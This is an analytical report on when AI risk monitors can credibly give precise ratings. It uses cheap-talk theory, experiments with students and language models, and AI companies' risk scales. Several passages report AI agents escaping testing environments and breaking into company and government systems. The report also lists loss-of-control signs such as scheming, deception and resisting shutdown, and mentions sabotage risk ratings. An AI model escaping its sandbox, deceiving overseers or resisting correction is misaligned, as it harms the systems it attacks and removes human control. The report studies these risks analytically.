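| 6. How does the audience react to exact figures? | In steps, at the edges of the credible levels | In steps, where the best response changes | In proportion, but weakly | Specialists in proportion, others hardly at all | With one jump at the line |

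The predictions in the first column assume that the monitor's bias is constant and that its audience has learned to allow for it. No single test is enough to tell a forced scale from a chosen one, because each result could have an innocent explanation or be misleading.

### Data that outsiders can check

Suspicion forces a monitor to use broad categories only when outsiders have to take its word, so published data are strong evidence that a coarse scale was not forced. METR publishes the raw data and analysis code for its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used them to examine one weakness, the assumption that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a human. Allowing for uncertainty about those times widened the intervals by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons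 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Outsiders can therefore use the published material to see that the estimates are rough, and why.

Data may also stay secret for reasons unrelated to the monitor's motives. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said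 it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

That is a plausible commercial reason, but readers can't verify it or the evidence. Critics quoted by Mother Jones also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The failed test is therefore little help in telling whether Anthropic, METR or neither is biased. It shows only that suspicion could matter here, because readers must rely on METR's judgement.

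The result can also differ from one report to the next, so an outsider should apply the test to each announcement separately. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, that it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where noted.

A published record can mislead in the other direction if the monitor chose what went into it. Transcripts can't replace measurements either. Haubrich expects that if a central bank had to videotape its policy meetings, the tapes would be as vague as its current statements, because officials would have the same reasons to be vague on camera.

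### Where the lines fall

In the simplest model, an outsider can work out the bias from the widths of the levels, because neighbouring widths differ by four times the bias. In Haubrich's example of the bank regulator, the three levels run from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 5/6 and from 5/6 to 1. Each is 1/6 narrower than the one below it, so the bias is 1/24.

If a scale changes level exactly where a government would change its response, such as by starting to require audits, the designer probably chose the cut-offs to fit those decisions. A bias may still shift the cut-offs slightly. In the example with three responses, a monitor's lean towards alarm moved them from 0.25 to 0.21 and from 0.75 to 0.71, while the middle level kept its width.

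Levels can easily widen without any bias. If severe danger is less likely than mild danger, an unbiased designer will make the more severe levels wider. Suppose the probability density falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at 1. The best place for a single dividing line is 0.38, which makes the upper level 24 points wider than the lower one. An outsider who wrongly assumed that all values were equally likely would infer a bias of almost 6 points.

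How wide the levels look also depends on the units. With levels of 1 to 4, 4 to 16 and 16 to 64 hours, each level is four times as wide as the one before when measured in hours, but all three are equal when measured in doublings. The outsider should measure each level's width by how much the audience's preferred response changes across it. The printed cut-offs may also differ from the ones the monitor uses, because a biased monitor gradually changes what its labels mean. Past announcements, compared with later evidence, are a better guide than the official definitions.

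Finally, a company may have set the cut-offs in its own favor before announcing anything. Caputo and colleagues note that, without regulation, AI companies themselves decide which levels of risk count as serious or unacceptable. A developer that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can set a high threshold for it and then report honestly that its models fall below that threshold. The cut-offs would match the points at which the company acts, but its bias would have influenced where it set those points.

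### Who gets the detail

A monitor can credibly give more detail to someone who wants nearly the same response as it does. If its bias is 0.04 relative to a ministry but only 0.01 relative to a safety agency, it can credibly use four levels with the ministry and seven with the agency. If the monitor sends much finer reports to its allies than to the public, that would suggest that suspicion limits the public scale. It would also rule out the explanation that nobody has finer knowledge.

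Access to detail often depends on secrecy or expertise rather than shared interests. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages missing from the public version. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Neither case shows that Anthropic regards METR as an ally, because METR may just be better than the public at keeping secrets and judging the evidence.

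A fairer comparison would use two recipients with equal expertise and the same confidentiality terms but different interests. If only the one whose interests match the monitor's gets more detail, limited attention and trade secrets can't explain the difference. If neither gets more detail, the scale could still be forced, because a monitor that expects its ally to leak may send everyone the same four levels.

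### Changing the interests or the rule

If the conflict of interest changes while the measurements stay the same, the number of levels in use should change only if suspicion was limiting it. A new source of funding, a new government or a stock-market flotation could change the conflict of interest. Newsroom America mentioned in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently gone public, which may have changed how much the company stands to lose from an alarming announcement. An outsider could compare its risk announcements from before and after the flotation. But METR's redacted assessment and its longer tasks came out in the same month, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to the flotation.

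Counting levels is also a rather insensitive way to apply this test. If a monitor's bias falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the narrow fourth level it gains may not appear in an announcement for years. But the top level shrinks at once from 65 points to 49, which is easier to notice. An outsider should also allow for changes in the danger itself, because a monitor that has announced only the two lowest levels may have had no reason to use the others.

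Agencies sometimes release more detail without any obvious change in their interests. In early 1995 the Federal Reserve began announcing policy changes on the day it made them. Haubrich suggests that modest changes like this may occur as an agency comes to understand the trade-off between precision and credibility.

In the binding-rule test, someone offers to hold the monitor to a finer scale. A monitor with squared losses and a constant bias of 0.04 should accept, because it would be far better off if its exact figures were believed. A designer who chose four levels for busy readers would gain little from the offer.

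But the monitor's answer is informative only if the offer of a stricter rule is real, with an auditor, a starting date and a penalty for breaking the rule. Any monitor can say it would welcome a stricter rule when it knows that nobody is about to impose one. A refusal is ambiguous too, because the monitor may have chosen coarse levels to persuade, may be unable to publish its data, or may fear that small errors in its tests would keep changing the level it announces. Letting it attach error bars would remove the last objection.

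### Steps or proportions

If the monitor publishes exact figures alongside its levels, the audience's reactions show how much of that precision the audience believes. A wary audience reacts the same way to every figure within one credible level, while an audience that trusts both the monitor and its tests reacts in proportion to the figure. Noise in the test weakens the trusting audience's reaction but doesn't make it jump between levels. With the test that gives a random number half the time, each extra point in the reading should raise the response by half a point.

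The important measure is how much the audience's response changes from one figure to another. An audience that subtracts the same amount from every figure is suspicious, but it still gets all the information in the figures as long as the monitor doesn't raise them to compensate.

A government may respond to risk announcements in steps even when it trusts the monitor. If it can only license or refuse a training run, its decision will change at a single threshold, however exact the figures it receives. To tell whether suspicion or limited options caused the steps, an outsider needs to know at what level of risk the government would change its decision if it had seen the evidence itself.

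A smooth reaction can mislead as well, because jumps in individual behaviour can average out across a large audience. Haubrich gives the example of a regulator addressing many banks, each with its own preferred level of risk. Every bank might react in jumps, but at different points, so the banking system would respond smoothly. The regulator would then benefit from small changes of wording, as in Conlon's objection, and the broad categories would stop being credible. Similarly, a stock index that moves in proportion to a published risk figure doesn't prove that any single investor believes the exact figure. The test works better with individual responses, such as how long each company in a group delays its next training run after figures of 62, 68 and 74.

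## How people, markets and language models behave in the same situation

Outsiders have to infer a real monitor's bias from indirect evidence, but experimenters can set the bias, tell both sides what it is and measure how much information gets through. Economists have run such tests on students since the 1990s, and in 2026 researchers ran one on language models. In both cases, less information got through when the bias was larger, as the theory predicts. But neither the students nor the models sorted the evidence on their own into the broad levels that the theory also predicts.

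### Students in the monitor's place

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the pioneering test. A sender privately learned a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message about it, and a receiver then chose an action from 1 to 4. As the experimenters moved the players' interests apart, the messages became less informative and the actions matched the numbers less often. The drop in matches was weak between treatments with adjacent levels of conflict but clear between those further apart. The most informative equilibrium didn't explain the results as a whole, but the messages grouped the numbers in a similar way.

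Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, point out that four numbers are too few for a sharp test. A receiver who ignores the messages should choose 2 or 3, which are equally good for her. If she breaks the tie by following the message, half the time she will look as if she believed it.

Their own experiment used the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each equally likely. The sender saw the number and announced one of the five, and the receiver responded with any whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the response exceeded it by a fixed gap that both players knew. For example, with a true number of 7 and a gap of 4, the sender earned 40 points from an accurate response and 84 from a response of 9. The players were mostly undergraduates at the University of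 California, Los Angeles. No two players met more than once, so a sender couldn't build a reputation with a particular receiver.

Because the numbers are 2 apart, the theory allows complete honesty with any gap up to 1. With a gap of 1.2, it allows two levels, one for 1 and 3 and one for 5, 7 and 9. With a gap of 2, the two levels are one for 1 and one for 3, 5, 7 and 9. With a gap of 4, it predicts that the messages convey nothing. The next table compares these predictions with what happened. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

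| Gap | Levels in theory | Number and message (theory / observed) | Message and response (theory / observed) | Number and response (theory / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Every observed correlation falls as the gap grows. But whenever the theory rules out complete honesty, senders reveal more, and receivers rely more on what they hear, than it allows. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*, and the journal version of their paper is titled *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006).

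The results in the last column, which are the ones that matter for decisions, are less encouraging. With gaps of 1.2 and 2, responses fitted the true numbers slightly worse than they would have in equilibrium, although the difference was statistically significant only at 2. The benefit of the extra information was lost because some senders told the truth to receivers who discounted it, while others exaggerated to receivers who believed them.

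With a gap of 4, the messages were clearly informative, but receivers took them too literally:

| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

More than half of all messages were "9", so senders lumped much of the scale together at the top. The true number was lower on average after "5" than after "3", because 35 of the 80 senders who announced 5 had seen a 1 and added the bias of 4. A receiver who knew how often each message followed each true number could have cut her typical error from 2.8 to 2.5. The messages therefore carried a little information, although the theory predicts none when the bias is this large.

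Receivers in these sessions would have earned more by ignoring the messages. They averaged 66 points, while the theory predicts 72 for a receiver who always chooses 5. Senders earned 37 points instead of the predicted 29. When Cai and Wang made payoffs less sensitive to errors, senders still overcommunicated, but receivers earned about as much as the theory predicts with a gap of 4. So an audience may not benefit from listening to informative messages, especially when mistakes greatly reduce its payoff.

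Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) call overcommunication a persistent theme in their survey of communication experiments. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarizes 25 years of results in the same way. It finds support for the prediction that senders convey less information as their interests diverge from receivers', but little or no support for the prediction that players divide the scale into intervals. Senders instead tend to report the true value plus some amount.

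Messages can hide levels. Blume and colleagues ask why a sender in the top level would say that the truth lies "between 0.51 and 1" when "1" would be more natural and would produce the same response. If every sender in that level said "1", a scale with few levels would look like precise but false reporting. The many 9s in Cai and Wang's data could partly come from such a level. But a gap of 4 should leave only one level, so the responses to 1, 3, 5 and 7 should not have differed as they did.

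### Honesty, limited reasoning or credulity

People may reveal too much because they dislike lying or care about the other player's earnings, or because they don't think far enough ahead. Lafky, Lai and Lim treat preferences and strategic thinking as separate components of behaviour, either of which could cause overcommunication. An aversion to lying would change the game, because the sender would have something to lose by exaggerating.

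Limited reasoning stops the spiral of exaggeration and discounting early. In the running example, a monitor with evidence of 40 announces 40 at the lowest level of reasoning, 45 if it expects the government to believe it, and 50 if it expects the government to discount what it says. Economists call these *level-k* models, where k is the number of steps of reasoning, and most people take only one or two.

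Announcements can remain quite informative when monitors stop early in reasoning about how much to exaggerate. Suppose half of all monitors announce the truth and half add 5 points. The government knows these proportions but not which kind of monitor it faces, so it subtracts 2.5 points from each announcement and is usually off by 2.5. In the three-level equilibrium for the same bias, its typical error would be 12.6. This advantage lasts only as long as monitors don't notice that exaggerating more would help them.

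Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their students to such types. Some senders always told the truth, and some always announced the response they wanted. Some receivers believed every message, and others subtracted the gap. A model combining these types with some random error reproduced the observed payoffs and correlations quite well. But so did a model in which players have correct beliefs about each other and make mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. We therefore can't tell from the fit alone which explanation is right.

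A third possibility is that receivers are too credulous, so senders have less need to be vague. Cai and Wang tested one version of this, in which receivers defer to the sender as an expert. They gave senders a signal that was correct 90 per cent of the time and random otherwise, which should have made them seem less authoritative, but it had no noticeable effect. Blume and colleagues suggest that credulity could be a habit carried over from everyday life, where it usually helps to believe people.

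*Cheap Talk Games* provides some evidence for limited reasoning. Taiwanese participants played a version of the game with five numbers and a simpler one with three. They overcommunicated, but their behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. That game is easier to think through because it has fewer possibilities, while an aversion to lying should apply in both versions.

The reason students overcommunicate matters for an AI monitor because its staff and the officials they advise are likely to reason further than students who are new to the game. If students overcommunicate mainly because the game is hard, professionals should come closer to the broad levels the theory predicts. But professionals may also reveal more than the theory predicts if the students' behavior comes from an inclination to be honest.

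Experience alone may not bring players to equilibrium. In one of Cai and Wang's sessions, 32 students played 31 rounds with a gap of 4 and showed no clear movement towards it. They learned the true number after each round but saw only their own games. A shared record helped in a different game studied by Blume and colleagues, where both players wanted the same outcome but the two available messages initially had no meaning. Players who could see everyone's past messages succeeded 48 per cent of the time in the first round and 95 per cent in the twentieth. Players without the record improved much less. Governments hear few AI risk announcements and often can't tell afterwards which were accurate, so they may take far longer than the students to settle into any equilibrium.

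An experiment by Frechette (2017) tested the claim that messages are uninformative because senders can't commit, by varying how firmly senders had to keep to a communication plan. When receivers could not verify the messages, more commitment led senders to reveal more information overall and to tell more to receivers who demanded more before acting. Both results support the theory. But without verification, senders conveyed less information than the theory predicted, so not every kind of sender overcommunicates.

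### Eight language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the monitor's place. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and had to send a single message with no explanation. The researchers fixed the main design in advance, with four models, five sizes of bias and 200 numbers for each combination. The instructions were neutral, told the model to maximize its payoff, or stressed honesty. The researchers later added several tests and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for a total of 39,569 calls.

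The information score is the fraction of the uncertainty about the correct bin that the messages removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), with the scale divided into 20 equal bins. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format in 16 per cent of its calls.

| Bias | Levels in theory | Information in theory | Information observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
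| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, but at a bias of 0.12 they still revealed about four and a half times as much as the theory allows. They typically announced the true number plus the bias and did not use categories. For example, a model with a bias of 0.04 that saw 0.40 would announce 0.44. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the messages were within 0.002 of this sum. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed payoffs or honesty.

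This is the first step of the spiral. The models could not take the second because each call was separate, so they got no feedback that the audience had discounted their exaggeration. The audience was a statistical procedure that estimated what each message meant by comparing the messages with the true numbers. It could easily subtract a constant exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. At a bias of 0.12, the losses imply that the audience's estimates were typically off by about 4 points out of 100, compared with almost 19 in equilibrium.

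### A measuring error that hid the levels

In another test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many levels the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries between them are. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the boundaries of the seven-level equilibrium to six decimal places in 80 per cent of its messages. Their original analysis had suggested that the models couldn't use the information they were given. In that analysis, GPT-5.5 appeared to use two levels and scored only 0.17 for information.

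The program that played the audience had misread the messages because it took the first number in each one and assumed a straight-line relationship between that number and the truth. This worked when every message was a plain figure, but replies could now also be labels or ranges. The program treated "Interval 7" as 7, and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. A program that interprets ranges, labels and plain figures separately found six levels and a score of 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53.

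A second mistake directly affected the count of levels. The counting formula penalized each additional level so heavily that it could never give a count above two, whatever the data. The researchers corrected the formula, then added a check that needs no statistical model: they searched each message for a range and compared it with the equilibrium.

On this check, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without a reasoning stage almost never did.

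A correct range doesn't prove that a model worked out the equilibrium, since the formula is standard and was probably in the training data. To test whether the models were just following the hint, the researchers gave them a number of levels that was two too high and impossible in any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated a range from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. No other model did this in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false number, using labels such as "Interval 9".

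The models that could describe the levels had no reason to use them. With a bias of 0.04, the sender's loss with this audience would be about nine times as large using the four-level scale as it would be announcing the truth plus the bias. Following the hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague were to their advantage.

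The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against the claim that bias forces messages to be coarse. It shows that a biased sender can be very informative if the audience has a long record of its messages and the truth behind them, and if the sender doesn't adapt when the audience discounts what it says. An AI monitor that wrote its reports with a language model might behave this way at first. But its staff could change the model's instructions after seeing how the government responded, and training could reward the model for messages that influenced those responses. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned by playing the game itself, and these agents also tended to reveal less as their bias grew.

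### Central banks and the jump at the line

Central banks offer a test outside the laboratory, because large audiences respond to what they say. In Stein's 1989 model, the public knows the Federal Reserve's interest-rate target, which is set at zero, but not its exchange-rate target, T. The Fed will later choose a money supply of T/2, a compromise between the two targets. But today's exchange rate depends on the money supply people expect, and it would reach T only if they expected a money supply of T. The Fed would therefore like the public to believe that its exchange-rate target is 2T.

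As Conlon sets it out, the lines between credible announcements must follow the rule

aᵢ₊₁ = 6aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁

where aᵢ is the i-th line, counting outwards from zero. If targets can lie anywhere from −35 to 35, one solution has lines at 0, 1 and 6, with matching lines on the negative side. A Fed with a target of exactly 6 wants the public to believe 12. If it says "between 1 and 6", the public expects 3.5, and if it says "between 6 and 35", the public expects 20.5. Both are 8.5 away from 12, so the Fed has no reason to prefer the false announcement on either side of the line.

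The disagreement in this model grows with the target and vanishes at zero, where the Fed has nothing to exaggerate. The rule therefore allows any number of levels, but extra levels only divide the small targets more finely. Once there are at least two levels on each side of zero, the outermost one always covers about 83 per cent of its side. So bias forces the Fed to be vague about large targets, but an outsider could learn almost nothing about the bias by counting the levels.

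In response to Stein's model, Conlon objected that broad categories hold only if public expectations jump when the wording changes slightly. For example, if the Fed had a target of 6 but wanted the public to expect 12, it could announce "between 6 and 18", and a public that took this literally would expect exactly 12.

The laboratory results give him some support. In Cai and Wang's experiment, average responses rose gradually with the message, from 2.8 to 6.6, although the theory predicted no change. But averages can hide jumps by individual receivers, and the senders could choose from only five numbers. Haubrich, who explains Stein's argument sympathetically, still calls it an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" justification for vague announcements.

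In a study that Wake Forest University publicized in 2026, Aeimit Lakdawala, Jinyoung Seo and Myungkyu Shim argue that the Fed can have reason to be vague even when it doesn't want to mislead anyone, because people build their expectations tightly around precise guidance. Lakdawala gives the example of a driver who arrives at 12:10 to pick someone up for lunch, which causes more anxiety if the driver promised to come at 12:02 than if the driver promised to come "around noon". When markets rely heavily on guidance about interest rates, news that changes the outlook moves bond prices more. Many households own bonds directly or through pensions, so these price swings can also change how much they spend.

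The economists also see a benefit in precise guidance, which helps people tell a temporary change in interest rates from a lasting one. The Fed has used both precise and vague guidance. In 2011 it promised low rates "at least through mid-2013", and at other times it has said only that its policy would depend on the data.

The finding that markets react more strongly to news when guidance is precise is some evidence against the claim that the Fed must be vague to be believed. If investors had dismissed the precise statements as attempts to steer them, the precision should have made little difference. But guidance about interest rates is easier to check than an AI risk assessment, because the Fed sets the rates itself and everyone can later see whether it did what it said.

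### When the audience misjudges the monitor's accuracy

Gati and Handlan describe how an audience can force a monitor to use a coarse scale even when both want the same response. In their model, the central bank can reveal its exact forecast if and only if the public correctly judges how accurate the bank's forecasts are.

For example, suppose everyone's starting estimate of an AI risk is 50, and a new test gives 80. The monitor knows the test deserves a weight of 0.8, so its best estimate is 74. The government thinks the test is less reliable and gives it a weight of 0.5, so it would respond to an honest report of 80 with 65. Both would want a response of 74 if they agreed about the test, but to get it, the monitor would have to report 98. If the test gave 20, the monitor would have to report 2. The government would learn to expect this exaggeration, and exact figures would stop being informative,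 as they do when the two sides want different things.

This is forced coarseness, but the usual remedies for bias wouldn't fix it. Replacing the monitor's alarmist director with a neutral one would change nothing, but publishing evidence of the test's past accuracy could help a great deal. An outsider who saw only the broad levels could easily blame the coarseness on the monitor's motives.

To test the model, Gati and Handlan examined the alternative statements that Fed staff prepare before each policy meeting. Between 2005 and 2018, staff usually prepared three, but the number ranged from two to nine. The first alternative leans towards supporting growth and jobs, and the last towards fighting inflation. The committee almost always chooses the second. The researchers treat many similar alternatives as a sign of precise language and a few very different ones as a sign of coarse language.

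A study of the Fed's draft statements estimated the Fed's confidence from how often words for uncertainty appeared in its meeting transcripts, and its reputation from newspaper reports. The Fed's language was more precise when it was more confident. In one analysis, the Fed considered more alternative statements when its reputation was poorer, as the model predicts, but in another, the precision of the statements did not vary with reputation. Because precision varied with the Fed's confidence in its forecasts, a monitor's announcements can become more or less precise as the quality of its information changes, even if its motives stay the same. But the drafts show only what the Fed considered saying, not how finely the public would have distinguished between the statements.

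### Stock ratings, credit ratings and coloured alerts

Brokers' stock ratings come closer to a test of what happens when bias falls. US rules introduced from 2002 weakened the links between analysts' research and their employers' investment banking. Many large brokers then replaced five-category rating scales, from "strong buy" to "strong sell", with three-category ones. If suspicion had limited the number of credible ratings, the rules should have allowed brokers to use more categories.

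The rules also required brokers to publish what share of their ratings amounted to buy, hold and sell, which gave them an administrative reason to use exactly three categories. The five earlier labels had probably never worked as five levels, because analysts very rarely told clients to sell, so dropping the little-used ones may have left investors with as much information as before. The switch to three labels is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that bias forces coarseness than it first appears. To judge whether the reforms made ratings more credible, we would need to compare how share prices responded to each category, and how often brokers used it, before and after the reforms, rather than just count the labels.

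Blume and colleagues mention Goel and Thakor, who use a version of Crawford and Sobel's model to explain why credit rating agencies sort borrowers into categories when creditworthiness varies continuously. In their account, an agency cares about both borrowers, who want high ratings, and investors, who want accurate ones. The agency would like to inflate ratings slightly, but with broad categories it could only exaggerate a lot, which it doesn't want to do.

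The cheap-talk model explains why credit ratings come in grades rather than on a continuous scale, but it less easily explains why there are so many grades. The main agencies' long-term scales have about twenty, counting pluses and minuses separately. In the uniform model, twenty credible levels require a bias below 1/760 of the scale, or 0.13 points out of 100. An agency paid by the borrowers it rates is unlikely to be that neutral. Either investors treat many neighbouring grades alike, or something other than cheap talk makes the finer grades credible. Defaults are public, so investors can compare each grade with what later happened to its borrowers, and an agency has a reputation to lose. An AI monitor that rates the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe has no comparable record.

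The US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts had the same difficulty. The scale used from 2002 to 2011 had five colours (green, blue, yellow, orange and red), but the department never used green or blue. The national level moved only between yellow and orange, and the single red alert, in August 2006, applied to flights from the United Kingdom. The system that replaced it in 2011 had two alert levels.

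The unused lower colours fit a monitor that leans towards alarm, which in theory stops using its lowest labels over time. But such a monitor should also come to rely on the top label, and the department almost never used red. The theory of cheap talk doesn't cover red alerts, because announcing one could itself disrupt travel and commerce.

The missing greens and blues also have simpler explanations. The threat may never have been low enough in the years after the attacks of September 2001, or officials may have feared the blame if an attack followed a reassuring announcement. That fear is a bias towards alarm, but it would have kept officials from using green even if the public would have believed it. We therefore can't tell from the colours used whether suspicion forced the scale to be coarse. To find out, we would need to know how airports, police forces and the public responded to each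 change between yellow and orange, and whether they would have responded differently to a level in between.

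## The AI risk scales in use, tested one by one

Most published scales for AI risk are rules that a company has written for itself. When OpenAI or Anthropic decides that a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, and outsiders only learn that it has done so. The issuer of an alert, by contrast, wants others to act. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, wanted airports and police forces to respond to its colour-coded alerts. The theory of cheap talk applies to alerts because the listener has to decide how far to believe them. A company doesn't need to be believed to add its own safeguards, so suspicion is unlikely to be why it has so few thresholds. But outsiders may suspect that it set the thresholds where they suited it or judged a model too leniently.

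The two purposes can overlap. The risk tiers that Caputo and colleagues propose trigger a company's safeguards and should also show the public how much risk society is accepting from AI.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had four levels when the company introduced it in December 2023: low, medium, high and critical. The April 2025 revision kept only High and Critical. OpenAI explained that the lower two had played no practical part in its safety work. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

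OpenAI had no separate action to take at low or medium, so merging the two levels didn't change its decisions. But outsiders make different decisions, and an insurer, for example, might have wanted to know that a model had moved from low to medium. The rating now shows only that the model is below High. Specialists lose less because they can read the test results in the system card, the technical document that OpenAI publishes with a major model.

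In cybersecurity, OpenAI used both thresholds in 2026. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it named Astra its first Critical model in the post *Path to Astra*. Readers therefore received four different messages from a scale with two thresholds: below High, High as a precaution, possibly Critical, and Critical.

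By Conlon's argument, a phrase like "possibly Critical" should be hard to believe, because a company could use it whenever it wanted a slightly stronger reaction. But OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The pause slowed the company down, which probably made the announcement more believable than the words alone would have been.

A Critical rating limits what OpenAI can sell, so readers who suspect the company of playing down danger can believe that rating more readily than one below High. Readers who think "Critical" also advertises a powerful product will discount both ratings.

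Lawsuits may make false reassurance expensive. In November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its experimental agents escaped their testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about AI safety, which OpenAI denies. If such suits succeed, companies will risk legal penalties for a false rating of "below High", and readers could trust that rating more. Companies may also respond by promising less. In October, OpenAI's answer to British MPs on rogue AI was "I cannot assure the committee", as Constantin (2026) reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*.

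### Anthropic's weapons thresholds and risk words

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could substantially help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it could substantially help more capable groups to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. As at OpenAI, the thresholds determine which safeguards the company needs, which is enough to explain why there are only two.

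In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true, because help with known weapons doesn't count towards CB-2. But an outsider can't easily check where help with known weapons ends and help with novel ones begins. The most informative test results would be dangerous to publish, so even a company with nothing to hide would withhold them. Since crossing the threshold would mean costlier safeguards, any bias in the judgement is probably towards "not crossed".

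Anthropic doesn't use a fixed list of levels to describe misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and rated the risk from the later Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can tell that the risk rose, but not by how much. Neither phrase commits anyone to a particular response.

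These ratings are closer to cheap talk than the weapons thresholds are. Anthropic has a stake in the result, outsiders see only part of the evidence, and the company can adjust its wording slightly each time. If readers discounted each adjustment, they would come to read "very low" and its qualified versions as a single broad level.

Rough measurement explains the vagueness equally well, because there is no accepted method for turning evidence about a model's motives into a probability. Anthropic could help readers tell the two explanations apart by publishing a numerical range. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, would convey "very low" and also show how little the company knew. If Anthropic felt able to publish such a range and readers took it seriously, suspicion of the company probably wouldn't explain the vague wording.

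Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) quotes a warning to investors in Anthropic's share prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". This sounds much more alarming than the "very low" ratings but does not contradict them, because the ratings concern particular models. Investors can also learn little from the warning about the size of the danger, since a company selling shares has a legal reason to list serious risks whether or not it considers them likely.

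### A loss-of-control scale that nobody has used

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which proposes a true alert scale. Policymakers and the AI industry would use it to judge how close AI systems are to escaping human control. The scale is modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels, the US military's DEFCON readiness levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases.

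The scale uses seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without authorization, pursuing a wrongly learned goal, and gradually drifting from safe behaviour. The levels depend mainly on where these signs appear and how often.

| Level | Name and colour | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline, white | No signs in research, testing or real use |
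| 1 | Low, green | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | High, orange | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two signs together |
| 4 | Severe, red | Widespread incidents, three or more signs together, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency, black | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

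Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and a June 2026 copy of the Institute for Security and Technology's web page for *AI Loss of Control Risk* doesn't list one. But the paper's evidence rules out the two lowest levels. It reports that all seven signs have already appeared in production deployments as well as in experiments, and Level 1 allows signs only in research. The scale therefore had at most four usable levels when it was published.

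Events since then have made the lower levels even less relevant. The Harvard Gazette reported that in 2026 AI agents belonging to four large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went rogue and broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the United States. That sounds like Level 3, and perhaps Level 4, but at least one of the best-known cases began in a testing environment. The criteria don't specify whether an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a real company counts as a research finding or a production incident. They also set no limit on how long an incident counts, so it is unclear how the level could ever fall.

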